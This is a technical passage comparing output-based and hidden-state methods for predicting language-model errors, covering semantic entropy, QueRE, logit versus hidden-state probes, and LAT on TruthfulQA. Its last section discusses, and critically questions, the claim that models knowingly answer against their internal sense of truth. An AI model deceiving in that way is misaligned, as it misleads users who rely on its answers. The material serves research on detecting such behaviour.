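Self-consistency needs only text. The researcher samples $K$ answers and measures how often they agree, for instance as the share that match the original answer $y$:

$$c(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,y^{(k)} = y\,]$$

Sam and colleagues use ten samples, so the share that match can take only eleven values, and many questions will tie. The share also depends on what counts as a match. In the example, about 3.6 of ten samples on average would repeat "The capital is Canberra" word for word, but 8.4 would name Canberra.

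Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, builds this matching by meaning into the score. They sample a set of answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model trained to recognise implication makes that judgement. On 300 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, another question-answering dataset. They then add up the probabilities in each group and take the entropy over groups:

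$$SE(x) = -\sum_{g} p(g \mid x) \log p(g \mid x), \qquad p(g \mid x) = \sum_{y \in g} P(y \mid x)$$

The entropy over the six separate answers about Australia is 1.47. Grouping them into two meanings, with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16, lowers it to 0.44. In practice, the groups come from a limited sample, but Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers were often enough. The method needs answer probabilities but no correctness labels. A text-only version can count the samples in each group instead of using probabilities.

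The scores can disagree. Suppose the same model is also asked "What is the capital of Turkey?" and assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "Istanbul" and 0.45 to "Ankara", with no other phrasings. It answers "Istanbul", which is wrong.

| Score | Australia (right) | Turkey (wrong) | Answer ranked as more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.55 | Turkey |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.77 | 0.55 | Australia |
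| Mean token entropy | 0.40 | 0.69 | Australia |
| Maximum token entropy | 1.28 | 0.69 | Turkey |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.69 | Australia |

The raw probability and the maximum token entropy put the pair in the wrong order because they penalise answers that can be phrased in many ways. Grouping by meaning helps, but only when the model is uncertain about its wrong answers. If "Istanbul" had a probability of 0.95, all five scores would rank it above the correct answer about Australia. Self-consistency has the same weakness, since a model that is confident in a wrong answer repeats it in every sample.

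### Asking the model about its answer

Self-assessed confidence could catch some of these errors. After the model has answered, the researcher adds a question such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and measures the probability of "yes". Sam and colleagues normalise this probability over "yes" and "no" so that other tokens don't affect it. To get a score before the model answers, they ask "Will you answer this question correctly?" Each score is a single number and requires one more short prompt but no labels.

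Only the score taken after answering can reflect a mistake in the answer, and it does so only if the model evaluates the answer better than it produced it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reports encouraging results for self-evaluation, which improved further when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one. Vashurin and colleagues describe the paper as showing that self-evaluation has an advantage over the raw answer probability for models with at least 70 billion parameters.

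The Anthropic paper also describes models trained to predict whether they know the answer to a question, without reference to any proposed answer. Training this predictor requires labels. It partly generalised to new tasks, but its probabilities were less reliable there.

### Follow-up questions as features

The method of Sam and colleagues, QueRE, extends self-assessed confidence from one question to about 50. The model first answers question $x$ with $a$. The researchers then append each follow-up question $q_j$ separately and record

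$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

A logistic regression on the vector $z$ predicts whether $a$ is correct. Like a last-token probe, it needs labelled examples, but it has only about 50 weights to fit. The researchers also add the model's self-assessed confidence before and after answering and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option.

The researchers wrote nine of the follow-up questions themselves, including "Are you sure?" and "Would you change your answer?", and had a GPT model generate 40 more. Many of the generated questions are unrelated to the answer, such as "Are you capable of generating poetry?" The researchers treat each probability as an abstract feature, without interpreting the replies as true or false, and the regression determines its weight.

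An ablation makes it doubtful that QueRE works only through self-knowledge. The researchers replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, including one about winds in an ancient forest, and still obtained useful predictions on three datasets, although real questions generally did better. The probability of "yes" after an unrelated sentence may still vary with the question and answer earlier in the prompt, even though it isn't a judgement of that answer, because the hidden states that produce it can depend on the earlier text. Asking the GPT model for more varied questions didn't reliably improve the predictions.

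Estimating each probability of "yes" from $k$ sampled replies adds some error. With $n$ labelled examples, Sam and colleagues show that the error in the fitted weights shrinks at the rate

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}\right)$$

so $k$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 71 for 5,000 examples. In a test with GPT-3.5, sampling cost less than two points of AUROC.

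QueRE can only use what shows up in the replies to its questions. Its authors note that it depends on those replies varying in a meaningful way, which may not hold for very weak models. (Its scores against hidden-state probes come later, with the other direct comparisons.)

### What "simpler" means

Researchers often present output-based predictors as the simpler alternative to hidden-state probes. The numbers below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

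| Predictor | Features | Access | Labelled data | Extra model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe on hidden states | 4,096 | Hidden states | Yes | None |
| Full-logit probe | 128,256 | Whole distribution | Yes | None |
| Top-$k$ logits | 128,256, all but $k$ zero | Top $k$ probabilities | Yes | None |
| Answer-option probabilities | One per option | Option probabilities | Only for a classifier | None |
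| Summed or length-normalised log-probability | 1 | Probabilities of the written tokens | No | None |
| Token entropy | 1 | Whole distribution | No | None |
| Self-assessed confidence | 1 | Probability of "yes" | No | One short prompt |
| Self-consistency | 1 | Text | No | About 10 answers |
| Semantic entropy | 1 | Answer probabilities, or text | No | About 10 answers, plus grouping |
| QueRE | About 50 | Probability of "yes", or text | Yes | About 50 short prompts |

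The log-probability of an answer is simpler than a hidden-state probe in every respect. A full-logit probe also uses only the model's output, but it has far more weights than a hidden-state probe, so if it predicts better, the better predictor is the larger classifier.

QueRE has few weights and needs little access to the model, but it takes more computation than reading a hidden state the model has already produced. For the 8-billion-parameter model on SQuAD, Sam and colleagues measured 0.89 seconds per example for the full set of questions, compared with 0.19 seconds for self-consistency and 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. Having few weights matters most when labels are scarce. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they had 1,000 training examples, which is about 20 for each QueRE weight but only one for every eight weights of a hidden-state probe.

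### Where log-probabilities predict badly

Log-probabilities depend on exact wording, so rephrasing a text can change them even if its meaning stays the same. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LogitTrace* with a perplexity score meant to detect mathematics problems that a model had memorised. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the score flagged 87.6% of the memorised problems in their original wording, 29.2% after rephrasing and 10.8% after translation into French. The 87.6% may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had chosen the memorised problems by checking whether the model could complete their text word for word. The drop after rephrasing was much smaller for Qwen-3-8B (from 70.0% to 63.7%), but for that model the score also flagged about 40% of the problems used as clean examples.

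A 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Kuhn and colleagues, found only a weak correlation between the log-likelihood of a generated answer and its correctness.

Predicting a model's habits from the probability of a description seems even harder. Song, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) had AI agents carry out 86 everyday tasks for their benchmark, *AGENTHABIT*. Another model labelled each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asked the user questions and how it handled conflicting requirements. For four open-weight models, the researchers then tried to predict the most common behaviour on each aspect without running any tasks. They gave each model a general question about the aspect, scored the written definition of each possible behaviour as a continuation, and picked the behaviour whose definition had the highest length-normalised log-probability.

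The log-probability score correctly predicted the most common observed behaviour of four models in 26 of 92 cases (28.3%). This was no better than uniform random choice, which the researchers calculated would be right in 33.3% of cases across 14 models. When the same four models answered a multiple-choice questionnaire about their own habits, their most frequent answers matched their most common behaviour in 45.7% of cases. The log-probability score was right for all four models on two aspects, the use of emoji and the timing of questions to the user, and wrong for all four on nine others.

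The scoring method may explain much of the failure. The prompt didn't list the options or ask the model to choose, so the score measured how naturally each definition followed the question. The score was also sensitive to length, since summed and length-normalised log-probabilities selected the same behaviour in only 30.4% of cases. The task was to predict a general tendency, whereas the log-probability of an answer concerns a single response. Song and colleagues didn't test hidden states, so their result doesn't show whether a probe could have predicted these habits better.

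## Must a hidden state predict at least as well as the logits?

A short argument suggests that a probe on hidden states can never do worse than a probe on logits:

1. The model computes its logits from a hidden state.
2. Computation cannot add information.
3. A probe on the hidden state therefore predicts at least as well as a probe on the logits.

The argument would explain why Sam and colleagues call it surprising that follow-up questions can outperform classifiers on hidden states. Both premises are true in some form, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The logits come from one hidden state, and researchers often probe a different one. A hidden state can also contain information that a linear classifier can't extract, and a classifier fitted on limited data may miss information that is linearly extractable.

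### Which hidden state the logits come from

The logits at each position, $z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$, depend only on the final layer's hidden state $h_L$ at that position. This vector therefore contains all the information in the logits, plus its own length, which the normalisation removes.

Researchers often probe a middle layer instead. In the 32-layer Llama 3 model, a hidden state from layer 16 passes through 16 more attention blocks before it becomes logits, and each block can bring in information from earlier tokens. If the last position receives information about the word "Australia" only at layer 20, the logits can depend on that word even though the layer-16 hidden state at that position doesn't contain it. The layer-16 hidden states at all positions together determine the logits, but a last-token probe uses only one of them. The logits also don't have to preserve everything in a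 middle layer, so either vector could predict better than the other.

A final hidden state also determines only the logits at its own position. The log-probability of a ten-token answer depends on ten sets of logits. The final hidden state at the end of the question determines the first set, and the other nine come from the positions of the answer's first nine tokens, which the model has not yet written.

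### Information that a linear probe can use

The premise about computation is the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Let $X$ be the final hidden state, $t$ the normalisation and unembedding, and $Y$ whether the answer is correct. The logits are $t(X)$, so they contain no more information about $Y$ than $X$ does.

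By the same reasoning, the prompt has at least as much information as any hidden state, because the model computes all its hidden states from the prompt. Sion (2026) makes this point about deterministic models in *Before the Choice*. A linear classifier on raw input can still do worse than a probe on hidden states, as Alain and Bengio's probe on raw pixels did when it was wrong 99% of the time. In other cases, the raw input works better. Sion trained a hidden-state probe to identify the path a model had not chosen in small symbolic environments. On 293 test pairs, the probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. The inequality allows both results because it doesn't limit how well a particular kind of classifier uses the information it has.

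Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does depend on the classifier. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that someone is able to use, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that predictor $f$ gives to label $y$ after receiving input $x$. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

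where $\varnothing$ means no input. The usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the improvement in the best achievable log score when the predictor receives $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a comparison of linear probes, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear classifiers.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. Given the public key and unlimited computing power, anyone could recover a message from its encrypted form, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. For a reader with ordinary computing power, though, the encrypted form has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. They call this a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes that description, arguing that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement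 is mostly about wording, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that doesn't have to obey it.

A model's later layers can turn information that a linear probe cannot read into a form that it can. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and the model's answer is correct exactly when they have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe on this hidden state has an AUROC of 0.5. If a later layer multiplies the two entries and the product appears in the logits, a linear probe on the logits separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, although the earlier hidden state already contained all the necessary information.

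Usable information also assumes the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$, but a researcher has only a predictor fitted to a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from $n$ examples. The bound typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For linear regression, it depends on limits on the norms of the inputs and the weight vector, but not on the number of weights. A full-logit probe with 128,256 weights therefore need not overfit more than a hidden-state probe with 4,096. The norm of the weights it needs may matter more, and that depends on the unembedding matrix.

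### The same linear probes in both spaces

Let $h$ now stand for the normalised final hidden state and $W$ for the unembedding matrix, so that $z = Wh$. A logit probe with weights $u$ computes

$$u \cdot z = u^{\top} W h = (W^{\top} u) \cdot h$$

which is the score of a hidden-state probe with weights $w = W^{\top} u$. The reverse also holds if every direction of $h$ has some effect on the logits, that is, if $W$ has full column rank. For any $w$, the weights $u = W(W^{\top}W)^{-1}w$ then give a logit probe with the same scores. Without regularisation, linear probes on $z$ and on $h$ are equally expressive.

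The hidden state determines every entry of $z$, even though $z$ is much longer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the hidden state has 4,096 entries and $z$ has 128,256. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a matrix whose rows are logit vectors has rank at most $d$, the dimension of the hidden state, however many inputs it covers. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck. Let $A$ be the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if $d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1$, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, whatever its parameters.

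The bottleneck restricts which distributions a model can produce, but if the unembedding matrix has full column rank, no information is lost between $h$ and $z$, because one can compute $h$ exactly from the complete logits. The restriction also seems to have little effect on the most likely tokens. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a hidden state with two or more dimensions is enough to identify the most likely token and match its probability to any precision. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend this to the top $k$ tokens for reasonable values of $k$.

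The equivalence holds for the normalised hidden state, but many probes use the raw one. Normalisation divides each hidden state by its scale, which varies between questions, so a linear probe on raw hidden states may rank the questions slightly differently.

### What a ridge penalty favours

In practice, researchers regularise their probes, usually with a ridge penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. This breaks the equivalence, because the two weight vectors that give the same scores have different lengths.

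Many logit probes $u$ correspond to the same hidden-state probe $w$. Any part of $u$ at right angles to all the columns of $W$ makes $u$ longer without changing a single score, so the ridge penalty eliminates it. What remains has the form $u = Wa$ for some vector $a$. Substituting this into $W^{\top}u = w$ gives $a = (W^{\top}W)^{-1}w$, and therefore

$$\lVert u \rVert^2 = a^{\top}W^{\top}W a = w^{\top}(W^{\top}W)^{-1}w$$

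A ridge penalty on the logit probe is thus equivalent to penalising $w^{\top}(W^{\top}W)^{-1}w$ in the hidden-state space, where an ordinary ridge penalty would be $w^{\top}w$. The logit version penalises a direction more heavily when movement along it changes the logits less.

For example, if a hidden state has two dimensions and $W^{\top}W = \mathrm{diag}(100, 0.01)$, a unit step along the first direction moves the logits by a distance of 10, and a unit step along the second moves them by 0.1. A logit probe therefore needs a weight vector of length 0.1 to read the first direction at unit strength, and one of length 10 to read the second. The penalties are the squares of these lengths, 0.01 and 100.

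Suppose also that the probe must predict $y = h_1 + h_2$, where the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal weight on each is 1. A probe that minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty gives each coordinate the weight $1/(1+\lambda c)$, where $c$ is the penalty for reading that coordinate's direction at unit strength. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$.

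| Direction | Penalty in hidden space | Penalty in logit space | Weight from hidden-state probe | Weight from logit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (moves the logits a lot) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Second (barely moves them) | 1 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The hidden-state probe shrinks both weights equally, so its predictions are still perfectly correlated with $y$. The logit probe gives the second direction almost no weight, and its predictions have a correlation of only 0.77 with $y$.

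If $y$ depended only on $h_1$, the same penalty would help the logit probe. With few training examples, the second coordinate might correlate with $y$ by chance and get a weight of 0.3 without regularisation. The ridge penalty would reduce this weight to about 0.27 in the hidden-state probe and 0.03 in the logit probe. The logit probe would then predict better on new examples, although its input contains no more information. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each probe generally can't remove the difference, because changing $\lambda$ scales the penalty on every direction by the same factor.

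The spread in this example is far larger than usual. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Weilun Xu (2026) measured the spread in ten open-weight models by sorting the directions of the hidden state by singular value, which is how far a unit step along a direction moves the logits. For the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, the mean squared singular value was 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions. A logit probe's penalty for reading a direction at that level is roughly 2.4 to 3.2 times its penalty for reading an average one, whereas the penalties in the example differ by a factor of 10,000. But Xu also found two or three directions with singular values near zero in the Qwen models, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports a sharp drop towards zero at about the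 755th of GPT-2's 768 singular values.

A small change in the logits can have a large effect on the prediction. When Xu changed the final hidden state along the bottom 5% of directions, the logits moved less than after random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. His explanation is that the leading candidates differ from each other along these directions more than the vocabulary as a whole does. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the difference between the logits for "cup" and "glass" can change which word the model predicts.

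For a logit probe, the penalty therefore discourages some of the directions that separate the leading candidates. The problem is small when the candidates are fixed in advance, because a probe can compute the difference between "yes" and "no" with weights of 1 and −1, at a total penalty of 2. For open-ended answers, the leading pair changes from question to question, so no fixed pair of weights can measure the difference every time.

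In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) study how far a model relies on a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. A logit-space penalty might make this property hard to find. In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, they took each hidden state's component along the bottom 5% of directions and shuffled these components between token positions. On the NQ-Swap dataset, the share of questions where the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%. Shuffling a set of control directions, chosen to damage ordinary text prediction equally, left it at 81%. The main intervention barely changed the model's accuracy on factual questions about cities, asked without a passage. The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%.

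Kuleshova and colleagues then used the share of the hidden state's length that lies in these directions to score reliance on the passage, and used that score in a detector for unsupported claims. If such claims depend on this part of the hidden state, a ridge penalty in logit space makes them harder to detect. But these results don't show how a linear probe on the final hidden state would perform, because the intervention was in the middle layers and a ratio of lengths is not a linear score.

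### Probabilities instead of logits

Softmax is not linear, so the equivalence between linear probes no longer holds when probabilities replace logits, even without regularisation. The information stays almost the same, because the probabilities determine the logits up to a constant added to all of them, but some properties become easier for a linear probe to use.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits $(\delta, -\delta, 0)$. The model answers correctly when $\delta = 2$ or $\delta = -2$, which occur equally often and give one of the first two tokens the highest logit. It answers wrongly when $\delta = 0$, which makes all three logits equal.

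| $\delta$ | Probabilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | right |
| −2 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | right |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | wrong |

Any linear score on the logits rises or falls steadily with $\delta$, so the wrong answers score between the two groups of right ones and the AUROC is 0.5. The same is true of every linear probe on the normalised final hidden state. A linear probe on the probabilities can separate right from wrong answers using only the third token, whose probability is 0.12 for right answers and 0.33 for wrong ones. This counterexample to the original argument doesn't depend on limited data, other layers or other positions.

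Log-probabilities behave much like probabilities here. Each is a logit minus a term that all tokens share, $\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. This term isn't linear in the logits, and a probe can use it whenever the probe's weights don't sum to zero. In the example, the shared term is 2.14 for right answers and 1.10 for wrong ones.

The usual log-probability baseline adds another non-linear step by first selecting the token that the model writes. In the example, that token's probability is 0.87 for right answers and 0.33 for wrong ones, so it predicts correctness perfectly without any training. A single number from the output can therefore beat a linear probe on the hidden state that produced it if errors depend on how evenly the model divides its probability among tokens. A non-linear probe on the hidden state could compute the same number, but it would have to learn to do so from training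 examples.

### Why follow-up questions fall outside the argument

When a follow-up question is added, the model runs again on the longer text. The logit for "yes", and so its probability, comes from a new hidden state at the last token, not from the one at the end of the original prompt. To compute this new state, the attention blocks can draw on the hidden states of every earlier token at every layer, while a last-token probe on the original prompt uses only one of them.

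The new run can't add information about the original prompt and answer, because the follow-up question is the same every time, but it can make more of the existing information usable. When asked "Are you sure?", the model may evaluate its answer by combining facts scattered over many tokens into a single probability that a linear classifier can use directly. A linear operation on a single old hidden state may not be able to produce the same result.

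The data-processing inequality still applies when a follow-up question is added. The final hidden state after "Are you sure?" contains all the information in the probability of "yes" at that position. A fair comparison would therefore use the hidden states from all 50 or so runs, but Sam and colleagues' hidden-state baseline uses a single last-token vector. Follow-up questions beating that baseline doesn't show that the model's output contains more information than the hidden states that produced it.

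### Image attributes in hidden states and logits

Fedzechkina and colleagues, at Apple, tested how much of a hidden state's information a linear probe can recover from the logits. They used three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision). They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object. They then trained probes to predict facts about the image from the vectors the model computed when generating the first token of its reply.

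Some of the images came from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects. The researchers used 2,400 of these scenes, plus copies with different types and amounts of noise added. A prompt named one object, the target, by its shape and the fewest other properties needed to identify it, for example "yellow sphere". The probes had to predict the noise and the properties of both the target and the background objects. For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment on MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

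The study compared three kinds of probe input. One was the hidden state from whichever layer did best on validation images. This was usually a middle layer, although the last layer was typically about as good.

Another was a trajectory of logits across the layers. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model had no further layers:

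$$\tilde z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Earlier layers don't necessarily represent information in the form that the unembedding expects. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) corrects for this by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, chosen so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible:

$$\tilde z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

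Fedzechkina and colleagues took the tuned-lens logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer. For a model with $L$ layers, this gives $2L$ numbers.

The remaining input was the top $k$ logits of the final layer. To use the same tokens for every image, the researchers chose the $k$ tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. With $k = 2$, these were "yes" and "no". With $k = 2L$, the input had as many numbers as the trajectory. The models have 33 to 41 layers by the researchers' count, so $2L$ is 66 to 82, and the largest set, $15L$, is 495 to 615.

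The probes were linear unless noted otherwise. The researchers standardised all inputs and chose the strength of regularisation by cross-validation, which makes the comparison fairer than one with the same default penalty for every input. They kept all versions of an image on the same side of the split between training and test data. The results for Llama-3.2-11B on CLEVR were:

| Input to the probe | Noise level (error) | Target colour | Target material | Target size | Background object count (error) |
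|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory, "yes" and "no" | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Top $2L$ logits | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Top $15L$ logits | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Top $2L$, only 20 visible per image | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.60 |

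The scores for colour, material and size are balanced accuracies (the average accuracy over the classes), where higher is better. The error is the mean squared error for noise and the mean absolute error for the number of objects.

The top $15L$ logits predicted colour as accurately as the best hidden state and came within 0.02 of its accuracy on material and size. In the other two models, the logits and the hidden state were also equally accurate on colour, and the largest gap on material or size was 0.06. None of the prompts included a question about the number of background objects, which was harder to recover. Even with $15L$ logits, the average error was 0.84 to 0.88 objects across the three models, compared with 0.60 to 0.73 for the hidden state.

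This pattern fits the linear relation between the two spaces. A probe on $k$ fixed logits has access to at most $k$ directions of the final hidden state, those spanned by the corresponding rows of $W$, and can reach more as $k$ grows. The linear relation doesn't explain why fewer than a hundred logits are enough for 0.75 accuracy on colour.

The top logits also contained information about properties that the prompt didn't mention. If the question was "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?", a probe could still predict the cylinder's size. Accuracy was well above chance with as few as $L/2$ logits, although the probes did better on properties that the prompt did mention. On the MSCOCO photographs, the researchers tested whether a probe could tell that a person was present when the prompt asked about something else:

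| Input to the probe | Balanced accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.93–0.94 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.50 |
| Top $2L$ logits | 0.73–0.84 |
| Top $10L$ or $13L$ logits | 0.90–0.92 |

The hidden state didn't always predict at least as well as the logits. When the researchers added noise only to the named object in a photograph, the error for Llama-3.2-11B was 0.40 from the top $13L$ logits and 0.42 from the best hidden state. The gap is small, but a strict version of the original argument would rule it out. The gap was larger for predicting how prominent the object was in the photograph. A small convolutional network had errors of 0.39 to 0.43 for the three models, compared with 0.45 to 0.48 for a linear probe on the best hidden state. The network used a larger tuned-lens trajectory, which contained the logits for every variant of "yes" and "no" (such as "Yes" and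 "NO") at every layer. The network isn't linear and draws on every layer, so either difference could explain its advantage.

In Fedzechkina and colleagues' results on CLEVR, predicting noise from the top two logits gave an error of 0.77 or 0.78 for all three models, less than a quarter below the baseline of 1.00. The top $2L$ logits reduced the error to between 0.05 and 0.11. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the top two logits predict noise with high accuracy.

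Commercial interfaces often return only the top 20 values, for tokens that vary from one image to the next. The researchers simulated this by setting every hidden logit to the smallest visible value. For Llama-3.2-11B, accuracy on colour with the top $2L$ logits fell from 0.75 to 0.33. Recognition of people in photographs fell to between 0.58 and 0.62, even with the largest set of logits. A baseline built from a few top values, such as the five that Sam and colleagues used for the GPT models, may therefore greatly understate what the full logits could predict. The visible logits still carry some information, since in two CLEVR tests with only 20 of them, the probes beat chance after as few as 100 training examples, and performance levelled off at around 5,000.

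These probes predict properties of an image rather than whether the model answers correctly. Noise comes closest to predicting behaviour, because it changes the answers. When the researchers added the strongest Gaussian noise to photographs that contained the named object, LLaVA's average probability of "yes" fell from 0.837 to 0.031. A full-logit probe trained to predict errors could therefore succeed by detecting noise or a difficult type of scene, without measuring the model's uncertainty about its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues raise a related concern that irrelevant attributes could bias semantic entropy in ways that average scores hide.

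## Cases where hidden states predict better than output probabilities

Hidden states predict better than outputs in many published comparisons, though this isn't guaranteed. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the method they are compared with. On one benchmark, the same reading vector outperforms the log-probability of an answer by about 40 percentage points, and a prompt that asks the model how truthful the answer is by about 11.

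### TruthfulQA and the original claim

Both figures come from Zou and colleagues, who tested the chat versions of Llama 2 on TruthfulQA. Each question in the benchmark's MC1 version has several possible answers, only one of them true, and a method scores a point when it ranks the true answer first.

The standard method ranks the answers by their log-probability as replies to the question. Zou and colleagues also tried a verbal method, in which they asked the model how truthful an answer was and offered seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high". They gave the phrases evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 and averaged them, weighted by the probability of each phrase. LAT instead ranks the answers by their scores along the reading vector for truthfulness. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over 15 runs for LAT.

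| Model | Log-probability | Verbal method | LAT, ARC questions | LAT, model-written examples | LAT, six benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 ± 4.0 | 58.9 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 1.6 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 54.2 ± 0.8 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 ± 3.6 | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 69.8 ± 0.9 |

LAT beat the log-probability score in all nine cases and the verbal method in eight. The exception is the 13-billion-parameter model with ARC questions as stimuli, where LAT was 0.7 points behind the verbal method. The difference is much smaller than the spread between runs, but that spread is a problem because a run one standard deviation below the average would score 45.0%, more than five points below the verbal method.

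The verbal method uses only the model's output, so its score suggests how much of LAT's lead comes simply from asking about truth. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the best LAT result is 39.9 points above the log-probability score, and the verbal method is 29.3 points above it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gains are 18.3 and 14.4 points. For the smallest model, LAT gains 27.9 points and the verbal method only 1.2, perhaps because a small model handles a seven-point scale badly.

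Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which puts some solved questions in the prompt before the real one. They gave LAT no more examples than the prompt contained. The table gives the average few-shot accuracy of the three models in per cent, then LAT's lead over few-shot prompting for each model in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Few-shot average | LAT's lead, 7B | LAT's lead, 13B | LAT's lead, 70B |
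|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | +9.3 | +12.2 | +10.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.9 | +4.8 | +1.0 | −3.4 |
| ARC easy | 84.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 | +3.9 |
| ARC challenge | 59.9 | +0.1 | +4.7 | +12.6 |
| RACE | 49.5 | −0.3 | +12.9 | +19.7 |

LAT was ahead in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The claim in the paper's caption that LAT wins on all five benchmarks is true of the averages over the three models, but not of the largest model on CommonsenseQA or the smallest on RACE. Each LAT figure is also an average over ten random sets of stimuli, so it doesn't show the occasional poor result that someone might get from a single reading vector.

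LAT's lead over the verbal method doesn't extend to every concept. When the task was to identify the more pleasant of two scenarios, the verbal method scored 80.3%, 78.7% and 83.9% for the three models, from smallest to largest, while LAT scored 79.2%, 80.4% and 79.4%. LAT lost less accuracy when the prompt suggested a random answer. For the smallest model, the verbal method then fell to 57.7% and LAT to 67.8%. For the largest, the two were almost equal, at 73.3% and 73.5%.

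### From a higher score to hidden knowledge

Zou and colleagues attributed most of the low TruthfulQA accuracy under the standard method to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth. This strong conclusion requires both that the model can tell which answer is correct and that it would still give a different one.

The log-probabilities are poor evidence of what the model would generate, because they are computed only for fixed answers that the researcher supplies. Suppose a question asks what colour makes bulls angry, and the options are "Red" and "No colour does, since bulls react to movement". A model might give "Red" a probability of 0.3 and spread the other 0.7 over hundreds of correct explanations, so the listed one gets only 0.001. The standard method would pick "Red" and record an error, although the model would answer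 correctly 70% of the time.

TruthfulQA's focus on popular misconceptions makes the problem worse. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it should give a popular falsehood a high probability whether or not its hidden states mark the claim as false. Zou and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose with model size under the verbal method but not under the standard method, and suggested that larger models may be less honest. Another possible explanation is that larger models are better at predicting popular misconceptions.

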